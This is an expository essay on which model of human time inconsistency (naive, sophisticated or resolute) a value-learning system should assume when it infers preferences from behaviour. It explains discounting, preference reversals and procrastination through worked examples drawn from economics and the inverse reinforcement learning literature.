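# Which Model of Human Time Inconsistency Should Value Learners Assume?

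## Preference reversals and the assumption a value learner must make

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their behaviour or statements. A modest example is a social network that uses someone's past clicks to choose which posts to show them. Researchers who want powerful AI systems to act on human values have more ambitious value learners in mind. All of these systems have to deal with people who often plan one thing and do another when the time comes. For example, someone resolves in December to exercise in January, then stays at home when January arrives. Economists call this time inconsistency. Its central feature is the preference reversal, in which a person prefers one option in advance and the other when the choice is at hand, with no new information in between.

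A naive person does not foresee their own preference reversals, a sophisticated person foresees them and plans around them, and a resolute person carries out the original plan despite them. Two people with the same goals can therefore behave differently, and a value learner that assumes the wrong type of person can infer the wrong goals.

### Why a learner needs a behavioural model

The most developed version of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The learner watches a person, called the demonstrator, and infers the reward function from their policy, which is their rule for what to do in each situation.

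To infer a demonstrator's rewards from their actions, an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the rewards produce the actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The IRL algorithm inverts this function.

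The word "optimal" in the original statement of the problem is already a demanding behavioural model. Later work usually softens it to Boltzmann rationality. The demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and α sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. Mistakes under this model are random, and those that lose more reward are rarer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) still describes IRL as assuming an approximately optimal human and calls this a big limitation, in its case because the human may be learning the task.

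Preference reversals go in the same direction every time, so they are not random mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that expects only random error will infer from this behaviour that the person prefers smoking. It may predict the person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they value, so good predictions do not prove that the behavioural model is right.

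Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot drop the assumption and infer the behavioural model from the data along with the reward. They assume the learner already knows the human's policy perfectly, so more observation would not help. In their terms, a planner maps each reward function to a policy, and a planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner outputs that policy when given that reward. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner is compatible with that policy when paired with that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward.

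Their construction yields several accounts of the smoker that fit the behavior equally well. The smoker may want exactly what they do and act on it, want the opposite and always act against that desire, or want nothing and smoke regardless. A learner that acts on the wrong account can do great harm. Whichever reward compatible with the behavior it chooses, it cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

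The standard remedy in machine learning is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here, because a short program can build each of the degenerate accounts from the policy, while a realistic account of human biases is long. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. This argument is less secure than the theorem. The length of a description depends on the programming language, as they acknowledge, and there is no settled definition of the "reasonable" languages to which they restrict the claim. But someone who rejects the argument still has to say which language to use and why, and that choice is in effect an assumption about people.

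They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. Such an assumption can allow for several models. Evans and colleagues treat the demonstrator's type as another unknown, and their algorithm assigns probabilities to three possibilities: no discounting, naive discounting and sophisticated discounting. Limiting the learner to these three types is still an assumption, and it excludes resolute agents.

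### Discount functions and reversals

Most formal accounts of reversals start from discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the longer one has to wait for it. A discount function gives the weight at each delay t.

Exponential discounting multiplies the value of a reward t days away by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so each extra day of waiting shrinks the value by the same proportion, whether that day is tomorrow or a year away. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that it remains part of the standard formulation of reinforcement learning. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has adopted it from there.

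Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward delayed by t the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. The proportion of the reward's value lost to one more day of delay is large at first and shrinks as the delay grows. Skalse and Abate point to many behavioural studies in which this curve describes people and other animals better than the exponential one.

A choice between $100 and $110 a day later shows how hyperbolic discounting reverses preferences. Suppose k = 1 and time is counted in days, as Evans and colleagues do. If the $100 is available today, it is worth 100 and the $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, about 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person prefers the $100 again. A k of 1 is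 steep, but any k above 0.1 gives the same reversal. An exponential discounter never reverses on this pair, because thirty more days multiply both values by the same factor, γ³⁰, which doesn't change their order.

Economists often prefer a simpler formula with similar behaviour. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, an immediate reward has weight 1 and later rewards have weights βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting, and β is the present bias. When β is below 1, it reduces the weight of every later reward by the same extra proportion. Phelps and Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to model how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to conflicts within one person. With the values he uses for illustration, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weights are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582, so nearly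 all the drop comes between now and the next period.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates a preference reversal with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would choose the seven hours. Both dates are then in the future, so β discounts the seven and eight hours equally, and seven still counts as less. On April 1, the seven hours are immediate and count in full, while the eight hours count as 8β (setting δ to 1 for simplicity). The person therefore puts the work off if β is below 7/8.

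### Strotz's result

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting changes the kind of agent one is modelling. He found that only exponential discounting guarantees that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep confirming it, provided nothing unexpected happens.

Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm that plan in 1957 only if the weight they give 1958 relative to 1957 has not changed. For this to hold for every pair of dates and every moment of review, the weight given to a future date must fall by the same proportion with each additional unit of delay, which means the discount function must be exponential. Strotz called this the harmony case.

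The result covers only discounting by distance from the present. This matters for interpreting behaviour because people also care about particular dates. In Strotz's example, he may give extra weight to champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that weight will stay the same as the day approaches, unlike any extra weight he gives it because the day is near. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that an agent acting in discrete steps is consistent exactly when the weights it uses at any later age are proportional to the weights it gave those same dates at the start. Someone who cares equally about every day up to a known final date, and not at all about later days, satisfies this rule without discounting exponentially. If the weights depend only on the delay, and in the same way at every age, only exponential discounting satisfies it.

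Lattimore and Hutter also show that an agent with a sliding curve can put off collecting a reward forever. Their agent counts rewards at the current step and the next one in full and ignores all later rewards. It can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. At each step it plans to wait one more step and then collect, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter in the same position collects a reward after finitely many steps.

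Nearly consistent discounting causes smaller losses, and Lattimore and Hutter prove an upper limit on them. But the limit adds up the changes in the discount weights from one step to the next, so small changes over many steps can still allow a large loss. A close fit from one day to the next is therefore not enough to justify assuming an exponential model.

### The gym example

Strotz's result also implies that "maximise discounted reward" is ambiguous for an agent whose preferences change with time, because the best course of action depends on the moment from which one discounts. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a small example about a gym.

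The agent starts outside and can buy a membership or go home. If it buys, it can then exercise or go home. If it exercises, it enjoys the benefits one step later. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. The discount function is hyperbolic with k = 1, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Joining and then going home is worth −1, and going straight home is worth 0, so the full plan is best. Once the agent has joined, the fee is in the past and the remaining rewards are one step closer. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so the agent's preference has reversed even though the agent has learned nothing new.

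A naive agent makes the plan that currently looks best, takes the first step, and then plans again. It joins the gym but goes home without exercising, which is the worst of the three outcomes by the preferences it had at the start.

A sophisticated agent chooses the best action given what it will actually do later. It predicts that if it joined, it would pay the fee and then skip the exercise, so it goes straight home.

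A resolute agent makes the plan that is best at the start and carries it out. It joins and exercises, even though going home looks better to it once it is a member.

In the algorithm of Evans and colleagues, an agent must simulate its own later choices to choose an action. The naive and sophisticated agents have the same rewards and discount function, and differ only in the delay they use in this simulation. The naive agent simulates its later choices with today's weights, which make exercise worth −8 + 10 = 2 after joining, so it expects to exercise. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, which gives the weights it will have by then. With those weights exercise is worth −1, so it expects to go home.

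The resolute agent can need a record of when it started, unlike naive and sophisticated agents. Skalse and Abate prove that every task certain to end within a fixed number of steps has a naive policy and a sophisticated policy in which the action depends only on the current situation. Some of these tasks have no such resolute policy, because the right action in a situation can depend on how long the agent took to reach it.

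Skalse and Abate prove that, under exponential discounting, the three definitions coincide with ordinary optimality. In the gym example, an exponential discounter joins and exercises if γ is above roughly 0.59 and stays at home if γ is below that. No value of γ makes it join and then skip the exercise. A learner restricted to exponential discounting would therefore have to attribute an unused membership to noise or infer rewards that make the visit to the front desk attractive in itself. Inferring the person's goals under each model requires a separate calculation, from behavior back to rewards.

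### What separates the types

Strotz described two strategies for a person who recognises the problem. One is to plan only what one will actually do, as the sophisticated agent does in the gym example. The other is precommitment, which means restricting one's later choices or attaching a penalty to them, using what economists now call a commitment device. Strotz took his nine-month salary in twelve instalments and gave up the interest. In the gym example, a sophisticated agent would give up anything up to 1 at the outset for an arrangement that forced it to exercise, since the full plan is worth 1 to it and staying at home is worth 0. Neither a naive agent nor a resolute one would give up anything, because both expect to exercise, though only the resolute agent is right about that.

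The resolute type entered the literature later, from philosophy. In *Connections*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen presents resolute choice as a workable answer to dynamic inconsistency and contrasts it with the myopic and sophisticated choice he finds in Strotz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), resolute choice appeals partly because other strategies require arrangements that can take a great deal of time, energy or money.

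| | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects, before joining, that as a member it would | exercise | go home | exercise |
| Behaviour in the gym example | joins, then skips | never joins | joins and exercises |
| Result, valued from the start | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pays for a commitment device | no | yes | no |
| Mispredicts its own later choices | yes | no | no |
| Acts against its preference of the moment | no | no | yes |

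Economists have looked for demand for commitment more than any other sign. Laibson notes that only people with inconsistent preferences will choose commitment, and O'Donoghue and Rabin add that only sophisticated people would want a smaller set of options. So a person who pays for a commitment device gives evidence of sophistication, or at least of some foresight. A person can also be partially naive, expecting some present bias in the future (β̂) but less than their true bias (β).

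A person who declines the device is much harder to classify. Naive and resolute agents both decline it, though only the resolute agent will follow through on the plan. Sophisticated agents may also decline. Strotz thought that people commit themselves less than his theory would suggest because an uncertain future makes it valuable to keep options open. To distinguish a naive agent from a resolute one, an observer has to compare what the person predicted with what the person then did.

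An agent's behavior is ambiguous even when it keeps its plan, because a patient exponential discounter would also join the gym, exercise and decline the device. The resolute agent differs in that it would rather go home when it reaches the gym door, but its attendance record does not show this. Some philosophers doubt that the conflict has to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michael Bratman, a leading theorist of planning, has more recently suggested that a plan may put rational pressure on people to change their current preferences. Someone who did so would keep the plan without acting against what they prefer at the time.

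Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three models fits people best, calling the question important but outside the scope of their paper. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who considered only naivete and sophistication, thought people show elements of both, because they sign up for alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs but also keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower to quit smoking.

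## The naive account: people do not foresee their own reversals

On the naive account, people who break a resolution meant to keep it. Strotz saw this pattern in familiar resolutions that begin "I resolve, starting next ...". A person plans to start saving next month, or to quit smoking after the weekend. When the date arrives, the person's discount weights have shifted with it, and the person makes the same resolution for a later date. Strotz called this the "mañana effect" and called people who never notice the inconsistency "spendthrifts".

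He supposed that people are born overweighting the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach most of them to plan consistently instead of becoming spendthrifts. His evidence about the rest was weak. He pointed to poor American households that overspent after payday, but his source put this down to anxiety about low and irregular incomes.

The labels "naive" and "sophisticated" apparently come from Pollak (1968), according to Tyson (2007) in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* recounts Pollak's observation that the two types' consumption plans always agree if utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction.

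### The case for assuming naivete

Economists mostly assumed sophistication, and Tyson argues that they did so out of habit. Laibson called it standard practice to model a consumer as a series of selves playing a game against each other, and cited three earlier papers. Those papers aimed to repair a flaw in Strotz's analysis of the sophisticated agent and did not address whether real people are sophisticated. Tyson also doubts some of the evidence from commitment. People have reasons to buy a house other than locking their money away, and tax-advantaged pensions may be a way for governments and employers to steer people rather than for people to bind themselves.

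In a 1991 lecture on procrastination, George Akerlof argued that people's preferences change and that people "fail fully to foresee those changes or even recognize that they have occurred".

O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that assuming sophistication can produce stranger predictions than assuming naivete. They suspect that economists prefer sophistication because it looks like the smaller departure from full rationality, and so seems more cautious. But a naive person with present bias will save too little in essentially any model of saving, whereas a sophisticated one sometimes saves more than a person with no bias. Someone designing a value learner therefore can't treat sophistication as the safe default.

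This removes a presumption against the idea that people are naive, but does not establish that they are. Tyson leaves the choice between the two assumptions to experiments.

### The naive policy

Skalse and Abate formalise the naive account as a rule that a learner can invert. Let Vₙ(π, s) be the expected reward from following plan π from situation s, discounted as if the first reward were n steps away. A policy is naive if, after any history, every action it takes is the first step of some plan that maximises V₀.

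The value the agent attaches to an action a is the naive Q-function:

Qᴺ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + max_π V₁(π, s′)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows the action. The first term is the immediate reward at full weight. The second is the value of the best continuation, whose first reward is one step away. A policy is naive exactly when it takes only actions that maximise Qᴺ.

The agent's mistake is in the second term, where it assumes that it will follow the plan that maximises V₁, although at the next step it will choose by V₀. Under exponential discounting, V₁ is γ times V₀, so the mistake disappears. To allow for random error, Skalse and Abate replace Q with Qᴺ in the Boltzmann model. The agent does not foresee these errors either, because Qᴺ is still calculated from the best continuation.

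### Four Saturdays

An example from O'Donoghue and Rabin shows how the mistake accumulates. Someone who usually goes to the cinema on Saturdays must skip one of the next four films to write a report for work. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, then 8, then 13. The report's benefit comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses, so only the losses affect the choice. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the person gives any future loss half the weight of an immediate one.

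| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Naive agent's best later date | Naive choice | When a sophisticated agent would write if it waited | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | second, 5/2 = 2.5 | wait | second, 2.5 | wait |
| Second | 5 | third, 8/2 = 4 | wait | fourth, 13/2 = 6.5 | write |
| Third | 8 | fourth, 13/2 = 6.5 | wait | fourth, 6.5 | would wait |
| Fourth | 13 | none left | write | none left | would write |

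The naive agent waits three times, each time intending to write the report a week later, and misses the best film. The sophisticated agent works backwards from the third Saturday, when it knows it would wait. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean writing on the fourth. Missing the fourth Saturday's film counts as a loss of 6.5, against 5 for missing the second's, so the agent writes on the second. It can wait on the first Saturday because it knows it will write on the second.

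A resolute agent that makes its plan on the first Saturday compares a cost of 3 that day with discounted costs of 2.5, 4 and 6.5 on the later Saturdays. It chooses the second Saturday and keeps to that choice, although a week later it would rather wait. If it had planned the day before, all four costs would have been in the future, and it would have chosen the first Saturday, as a person without present bias would.

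A weak bias can cause a large loss. Suppose β is 0.9 and the effort a task takes rises by 10 per cent every week. Next week's effort counts as 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of this week's, so a naive agent puts the task off every week until a deadline stops it. After ten weeks, the task takes about 2.6 times the original effort. A sophisticated agent with the same bias delays by one week at most, because effort two weeks away counts as 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09 times today's.

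O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this for tasks with immediate costs, assuming that no single cost or reward exceeds some limit. As β approaches 1, a sophisticated agent's worst possible loss shrinks to zero, but a naive agent's loss can come close to twice the limit for any β below 1.

Naive agents can even make choices that no time-consistent person would make. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a task brings a later reward of 1 at no cost if done in the first period, 8 at a cost of 5 in the second, and nothing at a cost of 1 in the third. With β = 1/2, the agent values acting in the first period at 0.5 and acting in the second at (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5, so it waits. When the second period comes, acting is worth 8/2 − 5 = −1 and waiting is worth −0.5, so the agent waits again. It ends up doing the task in the third period, at a cost of 1 and for no reward. A sophisticated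 agent would foresee the second delay and act in the first period.

This is a sign of naivete that involves no commitment device, but an observer must know the payoffs to recognise it, and the payoffs are what a value learner is trying to find out.

Tyson quotes an older complaint that naive behaviour, in hindsight, "makes no sense from any point of view". The person in the last example did not want that outcome at any date. People may well behave this way, so the complaint doesn't count against the naive account as a description. But a learner that looks for a reward function maximised by the whole course of behaviour will settle on one the person never had.

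### Partial naivete

Complete naivete is an extreme assumption, because most people know that they sometimes give in. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) therefore lets the expected bias β̂ lie anywhere from the true β, which makes a person sophisticated, to 1, which makes them completely naive. People in between choose today using β but expect that from tomorrow they will behave like a sophisticated person whose bias is β̂.

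In the four-Saturday example, a fairly small error can cause the full delay. An agent with a β̂ of 0.6 predicts it would wait on the third Saturday, because 8 is more than 0.6 × 13 = 7.8, so it writes the report on the second. An agent with a β̂ of 0.65 predicts it would write on the third, because 8 is less than 0.65 × 13 = 8.45. Waiting on the second Saturday then looks safe, and the agent finishes on the fourth, as the completely naive agent does.

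Without a deadline, a naive agent can delay forever. Suppose a task imposes a one-time loss of 50 and brings 10 a day from then on, with δ close enough to 1 to ignore. If β is 0.8, the agent counts doing the task today as a loss of 50. Doing it tomorrow also forfeits a day's benefit, but the agent counts the total loss as only 0.8 × 60 = 48. It counts the loss from a two-day delay as 0.8 × 70 = 56, so it will tolerate a delay of one day but not two. A sophisticated agent knows that its later selves have the same tolerance, so it finishes today or tomorrow.

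Now let β̂ be 0.85. The agent expects that tomorrow it will compare 50 with 0.85 × 60 = 51 and do the task. It can tolerate a one-day delay, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day after that, so it never does the task. Every five days it loses as much as the task would have cost.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this happens whenever the agent expects its future tolerance for delay to be at least one period shorter than its current tolerance. Tolerance comes in whole periods, so a very small error about β can be enough to cause it. If the task brought 12.4 a day, a β̂ of 0.81 would be enough. They prove that for any β̂ above β there is some set of tasks on which the agent delays forever. But for any given set of tasks that includes one worth doing, an agent close enough to full sophistication finishes. The harm from a little naivete therefore depends on the task as well as the person.

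Better options can make the delay worse. Suppose the task also has a quick version that costs 10 and brings 8 a day. If this were the only version, the same agent would do it at once, because 10 is less than 0.8 × (10 + 8) = 14.4. When both versions are available, the agent keeps planning to do the better one tomorrow and does neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that some people invest their retirement savings promptly when they have only one fund to choose from, but put it off when they have many. A learner that took the delay as a sign of indifference would be wrong about these people, who delay because they want to choose well.

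In such cases the person's present and future selves do not disagree about the outcome. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that another course of action would leave none of these selves worse off and at least one better off. The economist Asheim, also using a criterion that respects every self's preferences, concludes that partial naivete reduces welfare when people procrastinate.

β̂ belongs to one particular model of discounting, but naivete can be defined without it. Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, looks at which commitments people turn down. Suppose someone wants to eat healthily but chooses the healthy dinner only four times in ten. In advance, they should accept a lottery that gives them the healthy dinner with a probability of 60 per cent and leaves them no choice. A naive person refuses, expecting to do better than that unaided.

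Le Yaouanq applied this approach to forgetfulness. Participants could win a prize on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website, and beforehand they stated what fixed chance of the prize they would accept instead. By this measure, 56 per cent were naive, 29 per cent were sophisticated and 15 per cent were too pessimistic. Most of them knew they would sometimes forget, which fits partial naivete better than complete naivete. These proportions may not hold for broken resolutions, which involve temptation rather than forgetting.

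### Why experience might not end naivete

The main objection to the naive account is that it assumes people keep failing to foresee reversals they experience all the time. Someone who has put off a report for three Saturdays has had three chances to notice the pattern. Strotz himself thought that people who keep abandoning their plans may learn to distrust themselves.

Some evidence supports the objection. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, cite an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022) in which participants at first overestimated how much work they would do later. They became less naive after observing their own behaviour, and they applied what they learned to related tasks.

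In 1999, O'Donoghue and Rabin replied to the objection that people tend not to apply general lessons to the case in front of them. For example, people know that they are usually too optimistic about finishing projects, but are still too optimistic about the current one. In their later paper, they accept that learning would eventually end some delays, but suspect that it is slow and does not carry over from one situation to another. The 2022 experiment counts against part of this suspicion, at least for tasks that resemble each other.

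*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) proposes a reason why people learn little about their own impatience from breaking their plans. In this theory, people remember what they did but not all their reasons for doing it, and they firmly believe they are more patient than they are. When they smoke more than they predicted, they conclude that smoking must help them concentrate, or that it harms them less than it harms others, rather than that they are impatient.

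In their basic model, a product gives some enjoyment now and does future harm h per unit. Each day's enjoyment depends partly on a permanent average, with weight l, and partly on a signal the person receives that day. In the long run, the person overestimates the average by (β̂ − β)h/(1 − l).

Suppose that β is 0.7, β̂ is 0.9, h is 10 and l is 1/2. The overestimate is then 0.2 × 10/0.5 = 4, and with a weight of 1/2 it adds 2 to the enjoyment the person expects each day. Given the person's true bias, the harm should count for 7, but the extra 2 offsets some of that, so the person consumes as if the harm counted for 5, or as if β were 0.5. They also predict their consumption correctly, because they think the harm counts for 9 and overestimate the product by 4, which again leaves 5.

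Heidhues and colleagues call this "apparent sophistication". If they are right, accurate self-prediction doesn't prove that a person understands their own bias. The misunderstanding shows when circumstances change, because the person then overestimates how strongly they will respond to a new incentive to think ahead, or expects the next diet to go differently from the last. A value learner could not solve this by asking the person, who would sincerely report more enjoyment than the product gives them.

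The theory derives the consequences of a persistent self-view but explains little about why people hold on to it. Heidhues and colleagues appeal to people's wish to think well of themselves, and cite Fedyk (2021), who found that the average participant understood other people's present bias almost perfectly but was completely naive about their own. But the person in their model never revises β̂, which they admit is not literally accurate. They also say that nobody has explicitly tested for apparent sophistication.

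In Balzer and Young's model, people can overcome their naivete by putting time and effort into understanding their own mistakes, but they do so only if the loss from staying naive would outweigh that effort. Their example is a loan with low minimum repayments and the option to repay early. Naive borrowers choose it because they expect to repay early, then make only the minimum payments. A lower minimum earns the lender more from each naive borrower, but it also gives more borrowers a reason to work out what they will really do. A monopolist lender that understands this limits how far it lowers the minimum, which keeps the loss from naivete small enough that some borrowers stay naive.

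Consumers seem to need to know how much their naivete harms them before they can decide whether to end it. Balzer and Young acknowledge this puzzle and suggest that people may know in general that careful thought could reveal a mistake, without knowing which one. Alternatively, the model may be a shorthand for learning from experience, which is more likely when mistakes do more harm.

This theory is in tension with O'Donoghue and Rabin's result that people may procrastinate more on important goals. O'Donoghue and Rabin hold β̂ fixed, while Balzer and Young let high stakes change it. Some of the field evidence that Balzer and Young cite fits their view. Most payday borrowers, whose mistakes are expensive and repeated, predict their future borrowing correctly on average, though apparent sophistication could produce the same result. Subscribers, who lose a little each month, keep failing to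 cancel services they no longer value. If naivete depends on the stakes, a learner that finds someone naive about a streaming subscription should not assume they are equally naive about their debts.

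## The sophisticated account: people foresee their reversals and plan around them

On the sophisticated account, people know that their preferences will reverse, and they choose today's action with that in mind. Strotz called this the strategy of consistent planning.

### A game between selves

Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The oldest divides the income from an estate among them all, but he dies within the year and the next oldest, who has different favourites, takes over. The oldest can set up an irrevocable trust, which corresponds to precommitment, or he can be extra generous to his favourites now because they will soon be out of favour, which corresponds to consistent planning.

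Strotz's own solution to the planning problem was too simple. He concluded that a consistent planner behaves like an exponential discounter whose constant rate equals the person's true discount rate at a delay of zero. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 per day, a reward thirty days away would then have a weight of about 0.05 instead of 0.25. If this were right, a value learner watching the person's spending could not distinguish that person from a very impatient exponential discounter. But the calculation fixes in advance how much the person consumes in each short interval, so it leaves out the choice to spend more now and leave less for later. Strotz thought a version with this choice would be more complex, and said his work on it was unfinished.

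That version comes from game theory. Laibson replaces Phelps and Pollak's successive generations with the successive selves of one person. A consumption problem lasting T periods becomes a game with T players, each of whom controls spending for one period. The selves have the same β and δ, but each applies β to everything after its own period.

The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each self, whatever has happened before, does the best it can given what later selves will do. If the game has a last period, we can find the equilibrium by backward induction. The last self has no successor, so its choice is easy to work out. The self before it takes that choice as given and picks its own best action, and so on back to the present. The strategies must cover even situations that never arise, because each self needs to know what would happen if it acted differently.

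Skalse and Abate define a sophisticated policy in the same spirit, for any discount function. In the notation used for the naive agent, the value of an action under a policy π is

Qπ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + V₁(π, s′)]

and π is sophisticated if it takes only actions that maximise Qπ. The naive agent's formula has the best possible continuation in the second term, whereas this one has the continuation that π will really produce. The definition is circular, since π has to be a best response to itself. In a task certain to end within a fixed number of steps, backward induction removes the circularity.

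### Why economists adopt it

Assuming sophistication leaves the modeller little freedom to choose what people expect. As O'Donoghue and Rabin note, sophisticated people have "rational expectations" about their own behaviour, meaning that they predict it correctly, which is a natural assumption for economists. A modeller who assumes partial naivete must also specify β̂, people's mistaken belief about their future present bias, and a different β̂ can change the model's predictions.

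People also seem to expect that they will later want to abandon their plans. Strotz mentions people who ask for a good kick if they fail to do something, and actors who hire firms to manage their money. Laibson observes that agreeing to give a seminar is an easy way to make oneself write a paper. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that even the term "self-control" implies that people know their future selves may need controlling. How many people will pay for such control is a separate empirical question.

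Laibson models a sophisticated consumer who holds some money in a liquid account and the rest in an illiquid asset that takes one period to sell, representing houses and pensions. Each self uses the illiquid asset to limit the money available to the next self, who spends all that is available. But no self can lock away wages that have yet to arrive, so the model explains why spending rises and falls with wages even when the consumer is wealthy.

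In one example, wages alternate predictably between 1 and 0.8, apart from a slow upward trend, and the consumer has assets worth about three times their income. Spending changes by about 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent change in wages. Economists had already found that household spending follows expected changes in income, often even in households with large savings, and the standard model of saving does not predict this.

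The model also implies that easier borrowing can harm people. If β is 0.6, the consumer would need a one-off payment of 9 per cent of a year's output to accept an economy in which they could borrow instantly against the illiquid asset. A naive consumer would ask for no compensation, because they see no danger in easier borrowing.

This is good evidence that sophistication is a useful assumption, but other models also explain why spending follows income. Laibson mentions one in which impatient people keep a small reserve against bad luck. His own model predicts that people empty their bank accounts every period, which he admits contradicts many consumers' experience. He suggests that adding a need for emergency cash would solve this.

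### When foresight makes things worse

In the earlier example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, writing a report meant missing one of four Saturday films. In a companion example, the person has a coupon for one film and can't afford any others. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, the enjoyment is immediate, β is 1/2 and δ is 1.

| Saturday | Value of going now | Naive agent's best later film | Naive choice | What a sophisticated agent would see if it waited | Sophisticated choice |
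|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | fourth, 13/2 = 6.5 | wait | second, 5/2 = 2.5 | go |
| Second | 5 | fourth, 6.5 | wait | third, 8/2 = 4 | would go |
| Third | 8 | fourth, 6.5 | go | fourth, 6.5 | would go |
| Fourth | 13 | none left | would go | none left | would go |

The sophisticated agent knows that it would give in on the third Saturday. If it waited on the second Saturday, it would therefore see only the third film, so it would give in then too. Waiting on the first Saturday is then worth 2.5, so the agent goes to the worst film right away.

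The naive agent waits twice because it expects to see the fourth film, then gives in and sees the third. A resolute agent, planning on the first Saturday, values the four films at 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5. It chooses the fourth and sees it, although on the third Saturday it would rather see that day's film.

The sophisticated agent does badly even by its own preferences on the first Saturday. It values the fourth film at 6.5 and the third at 4, but gets only 3. It would give up to 3.5 for an arrangement that made it wait for the fourth. Without one, it ends up worse off than the naive agent, even though it predicts its own behavior correctly and the naive agent does not.

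A weak bias can do the same damage over a longer period. Suppose that β is 0.9 and that each of eleven weekly films is 10 per cent better than the last. The agent values next week's film at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times this week's, so a sophisticated agent that expects to see next week's film sees this week's instead. It therefore sees the first film, although the last is about 2.6 times as good. A naive agent waits until the tenth. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when rewards rather than costs are immediate, a very weak bias can severely harm only the sophisticated agent, which reverses their worst-case result for immediate costs.

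Foresight is much safer when the costs come first, as in the report-writing example. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan represent tasks of this kind as networks of points joined by steps, each with a cost, which the agent must cross from start to finish. They show that when δ = 1, a sophisticated agent's total cost on any such network is at most 1/β times that of the lowest-cost route.

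The proof works backwards and assumes that the limit already holds at every point the agent could reach next. The agent chooses its next step to minimise c + βC, where c is the cost of the step and C is the cost it will actually incur afterwards. If it took the first step of the cheapest route, C would be at most 1/β times the cheapest remaining cost, so c + βC would be at most the cost of the whole cheapest route. For the step it chooses, c + βC is no larger. Dividing by β shows that c/β + C is at most 1/β times the cost of the cheapest route, and the agent's actual total, c + C, is no larger than c/β + C.

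In the report-writing example, the sophisticated agent misses a film worth 5 when it could have missed one worth 3, which is within the limit of 6. The limit does not apply to the naive agent, which misses the film worth 13.

According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, foreseeing lapses helps people when it makes giving in now look worse, as with the report, and hurts them when it makes holding out look less worthwhile, as with the films. They expect foresight to help in most situations, but find no principle that guarantees this.

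A sophisticated agent can also behave as if it had the opposite bias. Suppose a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Writing it means missing sport on television worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively, and the paper brings a later reward of 12 if written on Friday and 18 otherwise. Someone without present bias writes it on Saturday. With β = 1/2, a sophisticated student knows they would put it off on Saturday until Sunday. On Friday, writing at once is worth 12/2 − 3 = 3 to them and writing on Sunday is worth (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5, so they write it on Friday, a day earlier than someone without the bias, and a learner could mistake them for someone unusually diligent.

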